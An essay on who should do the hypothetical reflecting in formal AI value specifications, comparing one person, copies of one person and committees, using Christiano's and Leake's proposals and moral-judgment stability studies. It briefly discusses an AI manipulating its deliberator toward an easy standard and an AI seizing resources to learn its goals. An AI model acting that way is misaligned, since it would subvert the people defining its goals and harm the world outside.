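# One person or a group: who should deliberate inside a formal value specification

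## What a formal value specification asks its deliberator to do

A formal value specification is a mathematical definition of an AI's goal that refers to the output of a precisely described process. In the proposals discussed here, that process is human thought. The designers choose a real person, describe a hypothetical setting in which that person has a very long time and good tools, and set the AI's goal to whatever the person would conclude there. The reflection never has to take place, because the AI acts on its best estimate of the conclusion.

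The deliberator is whoever does this hypothetical reflecting. The proposals mostly start from one person, but the idea doesn't require that. The role could also go to several copies of one person, who start out identical but can diverge, or to a committee, a small group of different people who deliberate together. A group that is good at one part of the job may be bad at another, so knowing in some detail what the job is makes it easier to choose between these options.

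### Why not write the goal down

The direct approach is to state what the AI should bring about. An instruction to minimize the number of people in pain fails because an AI could satisfy it by leaving no people alive, and every repair depends on the moral understanding of whoever writes it. The alternative is to specify the AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach "indirect normativity", and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned it into a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012).

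The design appeals partly because it divides labor. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the note that introduced his essay to the forum LessWrong, Christiano argued that people who face a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to the hypothetical person, who has a more relaxed schedule. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked the design for being more agnostic about metaethics. The designers need not settle whether there are moral truths, or what sort of thing they would be, because the deliberator can work on those questions too.

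One reader of the LessWrong note compared the plan to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon to work on the problem, and thought that living researchers should do the philosophy themselves. Another replied that the plan needs no exotic hardware, because designers can write the definition into a weak AI at the outset and let the AI reason about it as it improves. That answers the complaint about building something so elaborate, but designers still have to describe a person and a room instead of a good world. Whether this is better depends on which is easier to describe. There is a decent case that the person and the room are easier, since a person is a physical object that one can measure.

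### A definition that nobody can evaluate

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's definition to a piece of arithmetic: let $n$ be the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$. Writing this down takes a few characters. Counting the primes is hopeless, given that the upper limit has about $4 \times 10^{29}$ decimal digits. But $n$ is a perfectly definite number, and mathematicians know a good deal about it. The prime number theorem puts the count of primes below $N$ at roughly $N / \ln N$, which in this case is accurate to about one part in $10^{30}$. (Nobody can tell you whether $n$ is odd or even.)

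An AI with a formal value specification would similarly be fairly sure of its goal's broad features without knowing its precise details. Christiano's example is torture. If the AI can do any reasoning that people can, it can work out that the person in the definition would very probably condemn torture, and it can avoid torturing anyone without evaluating the definition.

The comparison with the prime number theorem makes the proposal look better than it is in one respect, because no theorem predicts what somebody would think after a thousand years with a computer. The AI would have to base its estimate on psychology and whatever evidence it could gather.

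### Christiano's 2012 construction

Christiano's definition has three parts: a person, an environment and an output. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He did not present it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The person comes first. The designers record a great deal of data about somebody, for instance by neuroimaging, and define a function $H$ that stands for that person's brain. Looking back in *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano described the recipe as taking "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". On the usual reading of "simplest", and if one ignores noise in the data, this amounts to

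$$H = \text{the shortest program } p \text{ such that } p(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every recorded pair } (x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is something that reached the person and $y_i$ is what the person did in response. The demand for simplicity does real work here. Infinitely many programs reproduce any finite record, including a mere lookup table that returns garbage for every input outside the record. A short program has no room for the table, so one hopes that it captures the mechanism behind the behavior and will respond to new inputs as the person would. Finding the shortest such program by brute force is far beyond any real computer, which does not matter for the definition, because nobody has to run the search.

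The environment is a computer, $T$, with unlimited time and memory but no intelligence. Christiano wrote in the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation* that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would be enough, as would a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. $H$ sends text to $T$, $T$'s reply becomes the next input to $H$, and the exchange continues for as long as the person likes.

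One reader objected that a man kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer a moral question may well go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would begin by making very pleasant surroundings (and perhaps company, which is a later stage of the proposal). The same reader then worried that the person would make the surroundings so pleasant that the work would never get done. Christiano himself added that a person who finds an apparently infinitely powerful computer on the desk will soon infer that the situation is hypothetical, and may then revise their views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. The environment, which he later called "favorable", can therefore change the values it was meant to draw out.

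$T$ also has a technical problem that matters for groups. The person must be free to run programs that need any amount of computation, so the designers cannot impose a general time limit. But a program that never halts would hang the terminal and leave the definition without a value to return, and a specification has to return something even when its deliberator makes a mistake. Christiano suggested a partial safeguard that lets the person safely run anything shorter than, say, a million years, and accepted that a complete one is impossible. One reader proposed giving $T$ an instruction that reports whether a given program ever halts, though this would make the result harder for the AI to reason about.

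Summaries tend to simplify what the deliberator outputs. In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, as in most informal retellings, the person comes up with a utility function and the AI maximizes it. Christiano's own comments on LessWrong instead describe a hypothetical process that just outputs a number, which the AI tries to control.

An AI can control the result of a fixed calculation if that result depends on what the AI does. The person inside the calculation has a computer large enough to work out the real AI's conduct, and can write a program that grades it from 0 to 1. The person can also decide what kind of thing deserves a grade, so the designers do not have to decide beforehand what a "world" is or how to list the possible ones.

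If the person's thinking depends on what the AI will do, the AI has a reason to steer the person toward a standard it can easily meet. One commenter regarded this danger as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another answered that the initial program should work blindly, with no input from the AI, so that the AI can't influence the reflection. Christiano agreed that people inside would eventually want to let the AI into their calculations, but only once they were powerful enough. If he is right, safety depends on the deliberator's judgment about when to do this, so it is reasonable to ask how likely any candidate, whether one person or a group, is to get impatient.

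Another objection is that an exact definition can be useless to the AI that has to follow it. Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original, and an instruction to search by brute force for the data that match. The definition still picks out the same person and the same number, but an AI that starts from the formal definition alone can no longer work out that torture is bad. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow the models people already have of one another, or simply ask. The critic doubted that an early AI would have enough computing power to reach the conclusion about torture even from the original data, and Christiano later called this a basic concern about the 2012 version.

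If the critic is right, the AI will for a time be capable but have little information about its own goals. Commenters feared that it might seize enormous resources to work them out, possibly devastating the world in the process. A committee plausibly makes this worse, because the AI must then predict several people and how they will argue with each other.

### A question, a day and an answer

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval or QACI, replaces the brain model with a stretch of real time. Orthogonal, a research organization, divides alignment into two tasks: finding a formal goal that would lead to good worlds, and designing an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. QACI is Orthogonal's candidate for the formal goal.

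In the basic version the procedure runs as follows.

1. A setup program generates a large random file (one gigabyte, in Leake's worked story) and puts it on the user's screen. This file is the "question", although it is pure noise.
2. The user spends a day with it and at the end saves a second file, the "answer".
3. Only then does the real AI start. Its goal depends on the answer that the user would have saved if a different file of the same length had appeared in place of the noise.

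Let $A(q')$ be the answer that would have come back if the question had been replaced with $q'$. The AI's goal is then whatever formula appears in $A(\text{“what should the utility function be?”})$, with the question padded out to a gigabyte. The answer the user actually saved was a response to random data, so it contains almost no information about the user's values. The random file identifies one place and time, because a gigabyte of random data will not appear anywhere else by chance. The day is already past when the AI starts, so the AI cannot tamper with it, barring exotic decision-theoretic effects.

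A day is little time to settle the future of the world, so Leake lets the answer be a mathematical expression that itself contains another $A(\ldots)$, with the day's notes inside as the new question. The next hypothetical user reads the notes, makes a little progress and passes on a longer set, and the chain ends when one of them returns a finished formula. This resembles the process in *Humans Consulting HCH*, where a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates that same person, who has such a machine too. In Christiano's 2012 construction, the person remembers the whole reflection, while Leake's user starts every day with the same brain and no memory of the earlier days except what is in the notes.

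Most of the work in Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* goes into defining "the file on the user's computer" mathematically. They start from the space of all computable universes, with more weight on the simpler ones. Within a universe, they consider pairs of functions. The first splits a state of the world into the file, which they call a blob, and everything else, and the second puts the two back together. Given the same "everything else" and a different file $q'$, the second function returns the counterfactual world in which the user opened $q'$. Pairs that are simple and quick to compute get more weight. Among the moments that fit, the formula favors the ones closest in time, so that nobody can change what the definition picks out by planting a duplicate of the file elsewhere.

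Leake and Persson look forward in time from the counterfactual world for an answer file with an identifying signature, and they interpret its contents as mathematics. The result is a scoring function over the AI's possible actions. They also considered a utility function over worlds but could not see that it helped. However, Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, thought that maximizing the expected utility of worlds might be a useful organizing principle for a system, and was unsure whether maximizing a value for actions would be a satisfactory substitute.

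The search may find several plausible locations for the question, and each can give a different scoring function. Leake and Persson combine these by averaging, or perhaps by a bargaining rule that makes it harder for one scoring function to threaten another (they mark the choice as undecided). So QACI needs a way to combine conflicting scoring functions even if it only ever has one user.

### Can a team occupy the interval?

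The standard descriptions have a single user, but Leake's list of possible extensions includes sending intervals to several people who can work together, and letting intervals communicate with one another, even by video chat. She also imagines one user asking for fifty separate chains of days, each with a different prompt, and one more chain to combine the results.

The mathematics is even more permissive than the list. Its terms stand for a question file, an answer file and the world that runs on between them, and none stands for a person. If five colleagues argued in the room all day before one of them saved the answer file, $A(q')$ would be the file the five would have produced. Leake and Persson do not work through this case, but their definitions do not seem to rule it out.

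Whether the team shares one interval or each member has their own makes a large difference. A team that shares an interval settles disagreements in its own way, and the definition takes whatever is in the file when the interval ends, even if that is only the opinion of the person typing. With separate intervals, someone has to specify formally how to combine the answers. One of Leake's readers thought that the whole alignment community working for six months would be more likely to succeed than one person working for a few hours, but added that this would amplify other problems.

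Christiano's construction is less suited to starting with a group, because $H$ comes from one person's record. A committee would require a model of each member and an exact description of the channel between them.

### What the designer has to fix

In either framework the choice of deliberator breaks down into four decisions.

- The number of members. Every additional person is one more thing to specify and one more mind for the AI to predict.
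- How alike they are. Copies start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, and a committee can be as mixed as the designers care to make it. Likeness is good enough for some purposes. Leake suggested putting a thousand slight variations of a question to a thousand instances of the user, so that a spilled coffee or a traffic accident in a few of them would not corrupt the chain. That protects against mishaps. It does nothing about a mistake that the user makes every time.
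- How they communicate, which could be not at all, or by notes, by video link, or across a table for years.
- The decision rule, meaning the procedure that turns the members' final views into the one output that the specification needs.

How much a group relies on its decision rule depends on how much its members talk. If five members never talk, the rule alone has to combine their answers. If they talk until they agree, they need the rule only when they fail to agree, because the specification must still return something. The form of the output matters too. Averaging five grades between 0 and 1 is easy, at least if the members mean roughly the same thing by 0.7, but nobody knows how to average five programs or five philosophical systems.

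### Three ways to be good at it

One can ask whether a deliberator finds a correct answer, whether its output stays faithful to the people specified, and whether those affected have reason to accept it.

Correctness covers mathematics, matters of fact and decision theory, along with ethics if ethics has correct answers. Someone who thinks it has none can still use the standard, because people can be wrong about how to get what they value. Faithfulness is about whether the output is what these particular people would really conclude from their own values, rather than the result of a bad model of them or of surroundings that drove them mad. Acceptability concerns the people who aren't deliberating, which is nearly everyone, since the deliberator will be a handful of people at most.

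Discussions of Christiano's proposal contain several cases where correctness and faithfulness to the person conflict. One commenter asked how anyone could know that a "reasonably intelligent human" is clever enough for the job, given that a village fool would clearly fail. Replacing the fool with somebody wiser makes a correct answer more likely, but gives up faithfulness to the fool entirely. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially the status games they play, and that many people may want to freeze their views against further reflection. On one reading, a process that respects that wish is faithful to them, but it also preserves any mistakes in the views they froze.

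Faithfulness and acceptability conflict most sharply over selfishness. Suppose people's real values have a large selfish component. One of Christiano's readers observed that the simulated humans would eventually realize this and have the AI value the simulations over the biological humans outside. That result would be faithful, and possibly even correct, but it would be a disaster for everyone not in the simulation. Another reader made the point more bluntly by asking what happens if the AI simulates Hitler.

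Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines a programmer who reasons that every goal he could choose comes from himself and is therefore equally selfish, so he might as well declare himself God-Emperor of Earth. The article replies that he is being a jerk and should look for the least jerky option. This objection is about who gets to decide, so it would hold even if the programmer's values were excellent.

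Changing the deliberator can affect an answer's correctness, its public appeal and its faithfulness to the original deliberator in different ways. Suppose Ann, reflecting alone, would conclude that people who live a thousand years from now matter half as much as people alive today, when in fact they matter equally. The designers add Ben and Chloe, and the three of them agree on equal weight, which is correct. The public may like this answer less, since it would require more of people now living. We can't tell from the output whether it is faithful to Ann. If Ben gave her an argument that she would endorse on her own, the new answer is arguably more faithful to her than her first conclusion was. It is not more faithful if she gave in after hundreds of meetings because she was tired of being the only one who disagreed.

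## Specifying one person

The surest way to keep Ann from giving in to her colleagues is to give her none. She gets the computer, a library and as much time as she wants, and whatever she concludes is the output. Christiano once put the one-person version in a single line, which comes to

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge the world } w \text{ to be after idealized reflection}.$$

The word "I" makes this option look simple, and most of its trouble comes from the same word.

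### What solitude saves

With a single deliberator, the designers have only one person to capture, which means one record of one brain in Christiano's 2012 construction and one user at one desk in Leake's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers have a 95% chance of capturing any given person accurately. Their chance of capturing all five members of a committee is then $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of using one person, because a bad recording technique would probably spoil all five captures together, and because a committee might outvote one badly captured member, a safeguard that a single person lacks.

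The specification also needs no decision rule, since Ann's final answer is the output. Nobody else is there to bargain with her, threaten her or try to reach the computer first. She could still go on thinking forever, so the designers have to specify an output for that case, but this is easier than resolving a disagreement. The AI's task is also easier because it has only one person's thinking to predict.

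The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees an advantage in deliberating alone for a related reason. In an essay on whether your values are whatever an idealized version of you would value, he describes a "ghost" of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and can replay history with something changed. The ghost has unlimited patience, but it isn't much smarter than he is, can't rework its own mind and talks to nobody. Carlsmith trusts it more because of these limits, since he can picture it and feels he understands it. When he lets the ghost make copies, bring in other people and build a civilization, he starts to wonder whether it would end up anywhere he wants to go. He finds it even harder to judge a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous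 mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

Designers have to commit themselves before they see any output, and people know far more about how ordinary humans think than about how galaxy-sized ones do. This is a reason to prefer an adviser they can picture, though being able to picture an adviser doesn't make the adviser right. But the ghost is ordinary only because Carlsmith stipulates that it is. Ann could use her unlimited computing power to alter herself beyond recognition without meeting anyone. A designer who wants Carlsmith's reassurance therefore has to keep Ann alone and also limit what she can do to her own mind.

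She also has no audience when she deliberates alone. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that people use morality partly to win status and to coordinate with each other, and asked how the ghost would deal with that. Carlsmith answered that the ghost starts out wanting status as much as he does, but that from outside society it would come to see him as one creature among many and care less about him in particular. The reader saw no reason why his own idealized self would change in the same way. His objection seems fair, because some people left alone for a century would lose interest in their reputation and others would still care about it.

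### Nobody to object

Suppose Ann has never taken the suffering of insects seriously. If she is wrong about this, the mistake goes into the output unless she happens to catch it herself. She does have the library, and a book is a way of hearing somebody else's objection. But she chooses which books to open and decides when an argument has lost, and she can't ask the author what she has missed. (On some reasoning puzzles, people who talk to each other do much better than people working alone.)

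More time does not reliably help, because the process that changes Ann's mind also changes how she judges that process. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehood or error of logic. An altruist may consider the book brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it opened her eyes. The same is true of much cruder methods, since someone brainwashed thoroughly enough will approve of the brainwashing. Ann's approval of her own reflection afterwards is therefore weak evidence that it went well. A colleague who had not been through the same process could at least tell her that she had changed.

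Because there is so little to correct Ann, the choice of person matters a great deal. In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the blogger Rabinovich objects to having a "philosopher-sovereign" at all. However long the philosopher thinks, an accurate model can at best predict what that person would come to believe, and that belief may be wrong. He also expects the choice of brain to be extremely controversial. He suggests that one solution is to simulate many brains, or everybody's, and look for some sort of consensus. This is close to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

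The first half of this objection would count against groups too, because what five people or eight billion people would agree on after long reflection is also just a fact about what they would believe. The second half does apply specifically to a lone deliberator, since nobody gave Ann a mandate and there are no other deliberators to offset her peculiarities.

How much Ann's peculiarities matter depends on whether reflective people converge. Rabinovich pictures the possible utility functions as a landscape with the right one on the highest peak. A thinker who always climbs may get stuck on a lower hill. The peak might have a beacon so bright that any traveler would notice it and set off again, but he doesn't think this is certain enough to bet the future of sentient life on. If there is such a beacon, almost any patient and sensible person will do, and a second is unnecessary. Otherwise,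 Ann's conclusion will mostly reflect her peculiarities. Carlsmith calls this an empirical question, and his guess is that reflective agents would disagree a lot and that even one person's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started.

The designers also have to decide which version of Ann to specify. Rabinovich notices that hunger makes him less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But our empathy depends partly on our capacity to suffer, and hunger is a form of suffering. One option might be to let the model get hungry but have it make decisions only after eating. He also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, so the model might need a simulated body and surroundings that allow both. Each of these choices looks like an engineering decision but may change the moral conclusions. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*,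 a survey of influences such as feelings of disgust and cleanliness, makes the same difficulty explicit. Calling an influence morally irrelevant already assumes some moral theory, although some influences look irrelevant on almost any theory.

### More than one Ann

So far we have assumed that Ann has one set of values, though she might describe them or reason about them badly. Carlsmith doubts that people are like that. He compares them with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Its makers can give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and check that the slot still contains the same words. He assumes that a human being has no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and wants, so there is nothing to hold fixed while everything else improves.

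Some of the wants conflict. Carlsmith describes someone who wants a co-worker to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Most people would say that the second desire should take priority because it is about the first, but Carlsmith asks why it should, since both are desires. Ann may also be torn about the procedure, such as whether to trust her intuitions or an elegant theory when they conflict.

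Commenting on the essay, Christiano wrote that a human does not seem to be a single coherent entity, and that different ways of idealizing someone could balance their conflicting desires differently. This is easy to see in a group, where early decisions about procedure often shift the balance of power, but he thinks it is quite important for individuals too. Suppose Ann wants to be useful and also wants a quiet life. On her first morning she uses the computer to abolish tiredness, which seems harmless. But tiredness was her best reason for wanting a quiet life, and without it she may never seriously consider that desire again.

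This removes part of the apparent advantage of using one person. Ann still has to turn conflicting demands into one output, so she has something like a decision rule, which neither she nor the designers have written down. Christiano suggests improving the person in small steps, with each version approving the next and the slightly improved person choosing any further steps. He thinks this works well for the most obvious repairs but quickly becomes less useful after that, because the remaining questions, about which kinds of idealization are best, are hard to answer.

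### The order in which things happen

In Carlsmith's example of how people come by their values, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into crypto and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met somebody else that week, you would now have different friends and probably different opinions. He worries that something similar could happen under much better conditions, and that even a person who learns and reads everything could end up with values that depend on the order in which they did so.

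The order in which Ann reads the books can still matter after she has read them all, because what she has already read affects how she responds to the next book. Suppose she reads a history of famines first, gives away half her money, and then reads the egoist novel as the portrait of a monster. If she had read the novel first, she would have become an egoist and then read the history as an attempt to make her feel guilty.

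The Pólya urn, a standard toy model from probability theory, shows how far this can go. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw one at random, put it back with another ball of the same color, and repeat. The proportion of red balls always settles down, and after a million draws it hardly moves. But every final proportion between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, and the first few draws largely decide which one you get. If Ann tends to find an argument more convincing when it suits what she already thinks, her views develop somewhat like the proportion in the urn. Rabinovich finds it plausible that the model's moral philosophy would stabilize in the long run. He may well be right, but even if Ann hasn't changed her mind for ten thousand years, she could have settled just as firmly on something else.

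A formal value specification still returns a definite output here, because it fixes the opening message, the state of the library and everything else that reaches Ann. But the designers have no good reason to prefer one arrangement of the shelves to another, and a conclusion that depends on such details is harder for the AI to predict.

### How steady one person's judgments are

Psychologists have measured how much people's moral judgments change over about a week, though nobody can test a thousand years of reflection. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas, with the characters' names changed to make them harder to recognize. The two sets of ratings correlated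 at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". 46% of participants never crossed it on any dilemma.

These changes would be welcome if people had thought of good reasons in the meantime. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong held a third session, with 241 of the participants. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, which one would not expect if they had been persuaded. Scores on questionnaires about open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking barely predicted who would change. About 16% of participants said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

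Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about the items on two general morality questionnaires were about as stable as judgments about artificial dilemmas, which suggests that the artificiality of the dilemmas does not explain the instability. Later studies used a more realistic choice, in which two patients need a kidney and only one can have it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated some pairs of patients in every session. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people, participants were at least 99% consistent on the easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, they gave their usual answer 86 to 88% of the time. Individuals ranged from perfect consistency to chance, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

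Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own apparent standards. This is mildly reassuring for relying on one deliberator, because a mistake about a near-tie matters little by that person's own standards.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of one person on two different days agreed 80% of the time on average, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. This gap probably understates the real difference, because the researchers used models fitted to single sessions to compare a person with themselves, but models fitted to all of a person's sessions to compare different people. An imaginary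 participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly scored only 89% on the single-session comparison. Real people scored nine points lower than that, which is a fairer measure of how much they drifted.

The largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people through three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. A model trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent decision process than for people who were stable in both. So one person is easier to predict than five only if that person's answers and decision process are stable.

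These findings concern laypeople who spent about ten seconds on each choice, which is not much like reflection. A patient Ann can also deal with random wavering by asking herself the same question again. If she leans one way 86% of the time and answers independently on eleven separate days, the majority will go the other way less than one time in 500. If she leans each way 50% of the time, the result is a coin toss however often she asks. Repetition only helps if each answer is independent of the earlier ones. If she acts on her first answer and chooses her next ten books accordingly, a passing mood will influence her later answers, like an early draw from the urn.

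### Choosing Ann

A designer who chooses the most consistent candidate may regret it. Keswani and colleagues found that people who weighed more of the patients' features were less consistent. The consistent participants tended to start with a simple way of deciding and came to rely even more on the feature they cared about most. This could reflect a well-formed preference or fatigue, and a designer can't tell which from the choices alone. The most consistent candidate may be someone who considers only the number of children. It would be better to retest candidates on hard cases over several months and ask for their reasons. A good candidate weighs many things and still gives much the same answer each time. When she does change her mind, she can explain why, and the change lasts.

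Professional training is not a substitute for this test. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which moral philosophers were swayed by several of the same irrelevant influences as everyone else.

Temperament probably matters as much as judgment. Since an early step can hand control to any of Ann's serious desires, the designers should ask what would happen if it went to the least attractive one. Someone with admirable principles and a strong wish to be obeyed is a worse choice than someone duller without that wish. Ann should be slow to alter herself, keep a record of what she used to think and why, and look for the best case against her current view. It helps if she likes being alone. A long written record would also help, because the AI needs something to base its predictions on.

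Careful selection can't remove every defect. The designers can screen candidates only for mistakes they recognize as mistakes, so they will miss any blind spot that Ann shares with the selection panel. If she gradually reaches a terrible conclusion by steps that each seemed reasonable, nobody else is part of the deliberation to notice. And if the designers run her deliberation only once, they can't learn how much her conclusion depends on the order in which she read things.

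## Specifying several copies of one person

A designer who wants to know how much Ann's conclusion depends on her reading order can run two copies of her, giving one the books in their original order and the other the same books in a different order. If the copies reach different conclusions, the order mattered. Extra copies are easy to specify because the designers can reuse one record of one brain. The invented 95% chance of capturing Ann accurately stays at 95% whether the specification contains two of her or two thousand, although a bad capture would spoil all of them. The designers do have to add a decision rule and a channel between the copies.

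### What another Ann can do

The most obvious benefit of specifying several copies is more working time, but this matters less than it seems. Ten copies of Ann who think for a thousand years do ten thousand years of work, and so does one Ann who thinks for ten thousand years. Nobody has to wait longer for the single Ann's answer, because the reflection never takes place.

One Ann can't work for ten thousand years and still be the person the designers chose. Suppose the job needs forty years of economics and forty years of population ethics, which studies how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. If Ann studies economics first, she will read the ethics as an economist. Two copies can take one subject each, so that neither subject influences how the other is first read. The copies should also find it easy to talk, since they have the same habits of speech and, at first,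 the same aims.

Copies can usefully check each other's work for a similar reason. Someone who has reread her own proof many times tends to see what she meant to write, while a copy who hasn't read it may notice a missing minus sign. The copy is much less likely to notice a false premise that they both learned at school.

### Explorers and supervisors

Keeping one copy unchanged matters most when a line of thought might damage whoever follows it. For example, one copy can read the novel that turns its readers into egoists while another does not, and then the two can compare their views. Carlsmith imagines something like this for his ghost, with many copies watching over one that tries something risky.

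A commenter on his essay suggested a stricter procedure. A supervisor copy locks many explorer copies in a secure room, where they pursue the risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor may read it only if every explorer claims not to have encountered an idea that corrupts the people who learn it, and passes a lie-detector test on that claim.

The test would catch an explorer who knows that something has gone wrong and wants to hide it, but not a sincere convert, who believes that the novel showed her the truth and can honestly deny any corruption. It may also be too strict. If each harmless explorer has a 2% chance of failing by accident (an invented figure), a good conclusion from a group of fifty would pass only 36% of the time.

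The supervisor has a better test, because she knows what the explorers were like an hour before they went in. She can answer a long list of questions herself, ask them the same questions afterwards, and find out which answers changed and why. If the explorers can't give any argument that sways a copy who hasn't read the novel, that is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since a person may have to experience some things to understand them.

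None of this helps with a mistake Ann started with. If she has never taken the suffering of insects seriously, the supervisor hasn't either, and may think that exploring has damaged the judgment of an explorer who comes back worried about beetles.

### Why not a hundred?

Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that ten other copies, with a thousand years to examine each step, would endorse it. He then asks why he shouldn't specify a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking, and the choice feels to him like a contest to name the largest number.

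For one kind of question, statistics can say how much the extra ninety copies would add. Suppose that the question has a correct numerical answer $\theta$ and that copy $i$ gives the judgment $x_i = \theta + e_i$. The errors $e_i$ have mean zero and equal variance $s^2$, and every pair of them has correlation $r$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so $n$ judgments contribute $n$ terms of size $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the expected squared error of the average:

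$$\frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right].$$

The term $rs^2$ is the error that all members share, and it doesn't depend on $n$. The rest is private error, which varies independently between members and shrinks as $n$ grows. The results below assume $s^2 = 1$ and use invented correlations of 0.8 between copies and 0.3 between different people.

| Who judges | Correlation $r$ | Expected squared error of the average |
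|---|---|---|
| One Ann | none | 1 |
| Ten copies of Ann | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| A hundred copies | 0.8 | 0.802 |
| Unlimited copies | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two different people | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Five different people | 0.3 | 0.44 |

Going from ten copies to a hundred removes less than 2% of the original error, and with these numbers two different people do better than any number of Anns. In general, $n$ correlated judgments are worth $n/[1+(n-1)r]$ independent ones. A hundred copies are therefore worth about 1.25 independent judges, and *Odds Law* (2026) notes that adding members can never raise the figure above $1/r$.

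The comparison is a little unfair to Ann because it assumes that each of the five is as good as she is, when the designers may have picked her from thousands of candidates. If each of the five had an error variance of 1.82 instead of 1, together they would do only as well as her hundred copies. A designer can therefore reasonably prefer the copies only if Ann's expected squared error is at most slightly more than half that of the people who would otherwise join her.

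### What counts as an error

The formula assumes that each question has a correct answer, because it measures error as the distance from that answer. It also assumes that the errors average to zero across the questions. If everyone, including Ann, tends to miss in the same direction by an amount $b$, then every figure in the table is too low by $b^2$.

Someone who thinks ethics has no correct answers can replace $\theta$ with a different target, such as what Ann would conclude from her own values if nothing went wrong. Copies do much better by this standard, which is called faithfulness. Ann's unusual values no longer count as part of the shared error, because they are what the designers want to measure. The errors left for averaging to remove are mostly due to bad moods and accidents of reading order. Five different people would be a poor way to measure Ann's values. The copies can still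 share an error, for example if the library misleads them all.

The formula gives no basis for choosing between these targets, and it doesn't answer Carlsmith on his own terms. His process is supposed to determine what is valuable, so there is no independent $\theta$ against which to measure its error. And if Ann could have reached several quite different conclusions, all equally her own, averaging her copies only gives a point somewhere between them.

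On yes-or-no questions, the copies would vote instead of averaging. If 101 copies answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. *Odds Law* points out that shared influences only slow the majority's approach to the right answer if they never push the voters below an even chance of being right. But if a question pulls most of the voters toward the wrong answer, adding more copies won't correct the result. More copies make the result follow Ann's own tendency more consistently, which helps on questions she tends to get right and hurts on the others.

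### When all the copies agree

Agreement among ten copies of Ann may add little evidence that their answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann is right about 70% of the yes-or-no questions in some field. On 80% of these questions, her copies all give the same answer, right or wrong. On the other 20%, they answer independently. (This makes the correlation between any two copies exactly 0.8.) If all ten agree, the chance that they are right is 70.2%, hardly better than asking Ann once. If ten independent people, each right 70% of the time, all agreed, the chance that they were right would be about 99.98%.

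Five different people with a correlation of 0.3 fall much closer to the copies than to that ideal. If they agree, the same kind of calculation gives a 78% chance that they are right.

If the designers varied the copies' moods and the order of the books, agreement among the copies does show that the conclusion holds despite those changes. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that Ann's answer to this question depends on accidents, which a single run would not have revealed.

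Giving each member one vote can mislead badly if a group includes copies of one person alongside other people. *Hidden Clones* (2026) makes this point about families of near-identical voters in groups of AI models that interpret images. A large family contributes about one effective vote, but a flat count gives it one vote per member. Similarly, a hundred copies of Ann would outvote Ben and Chloe every time while adding almost nothing to what one Ann knows.

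### A second guess or a second person

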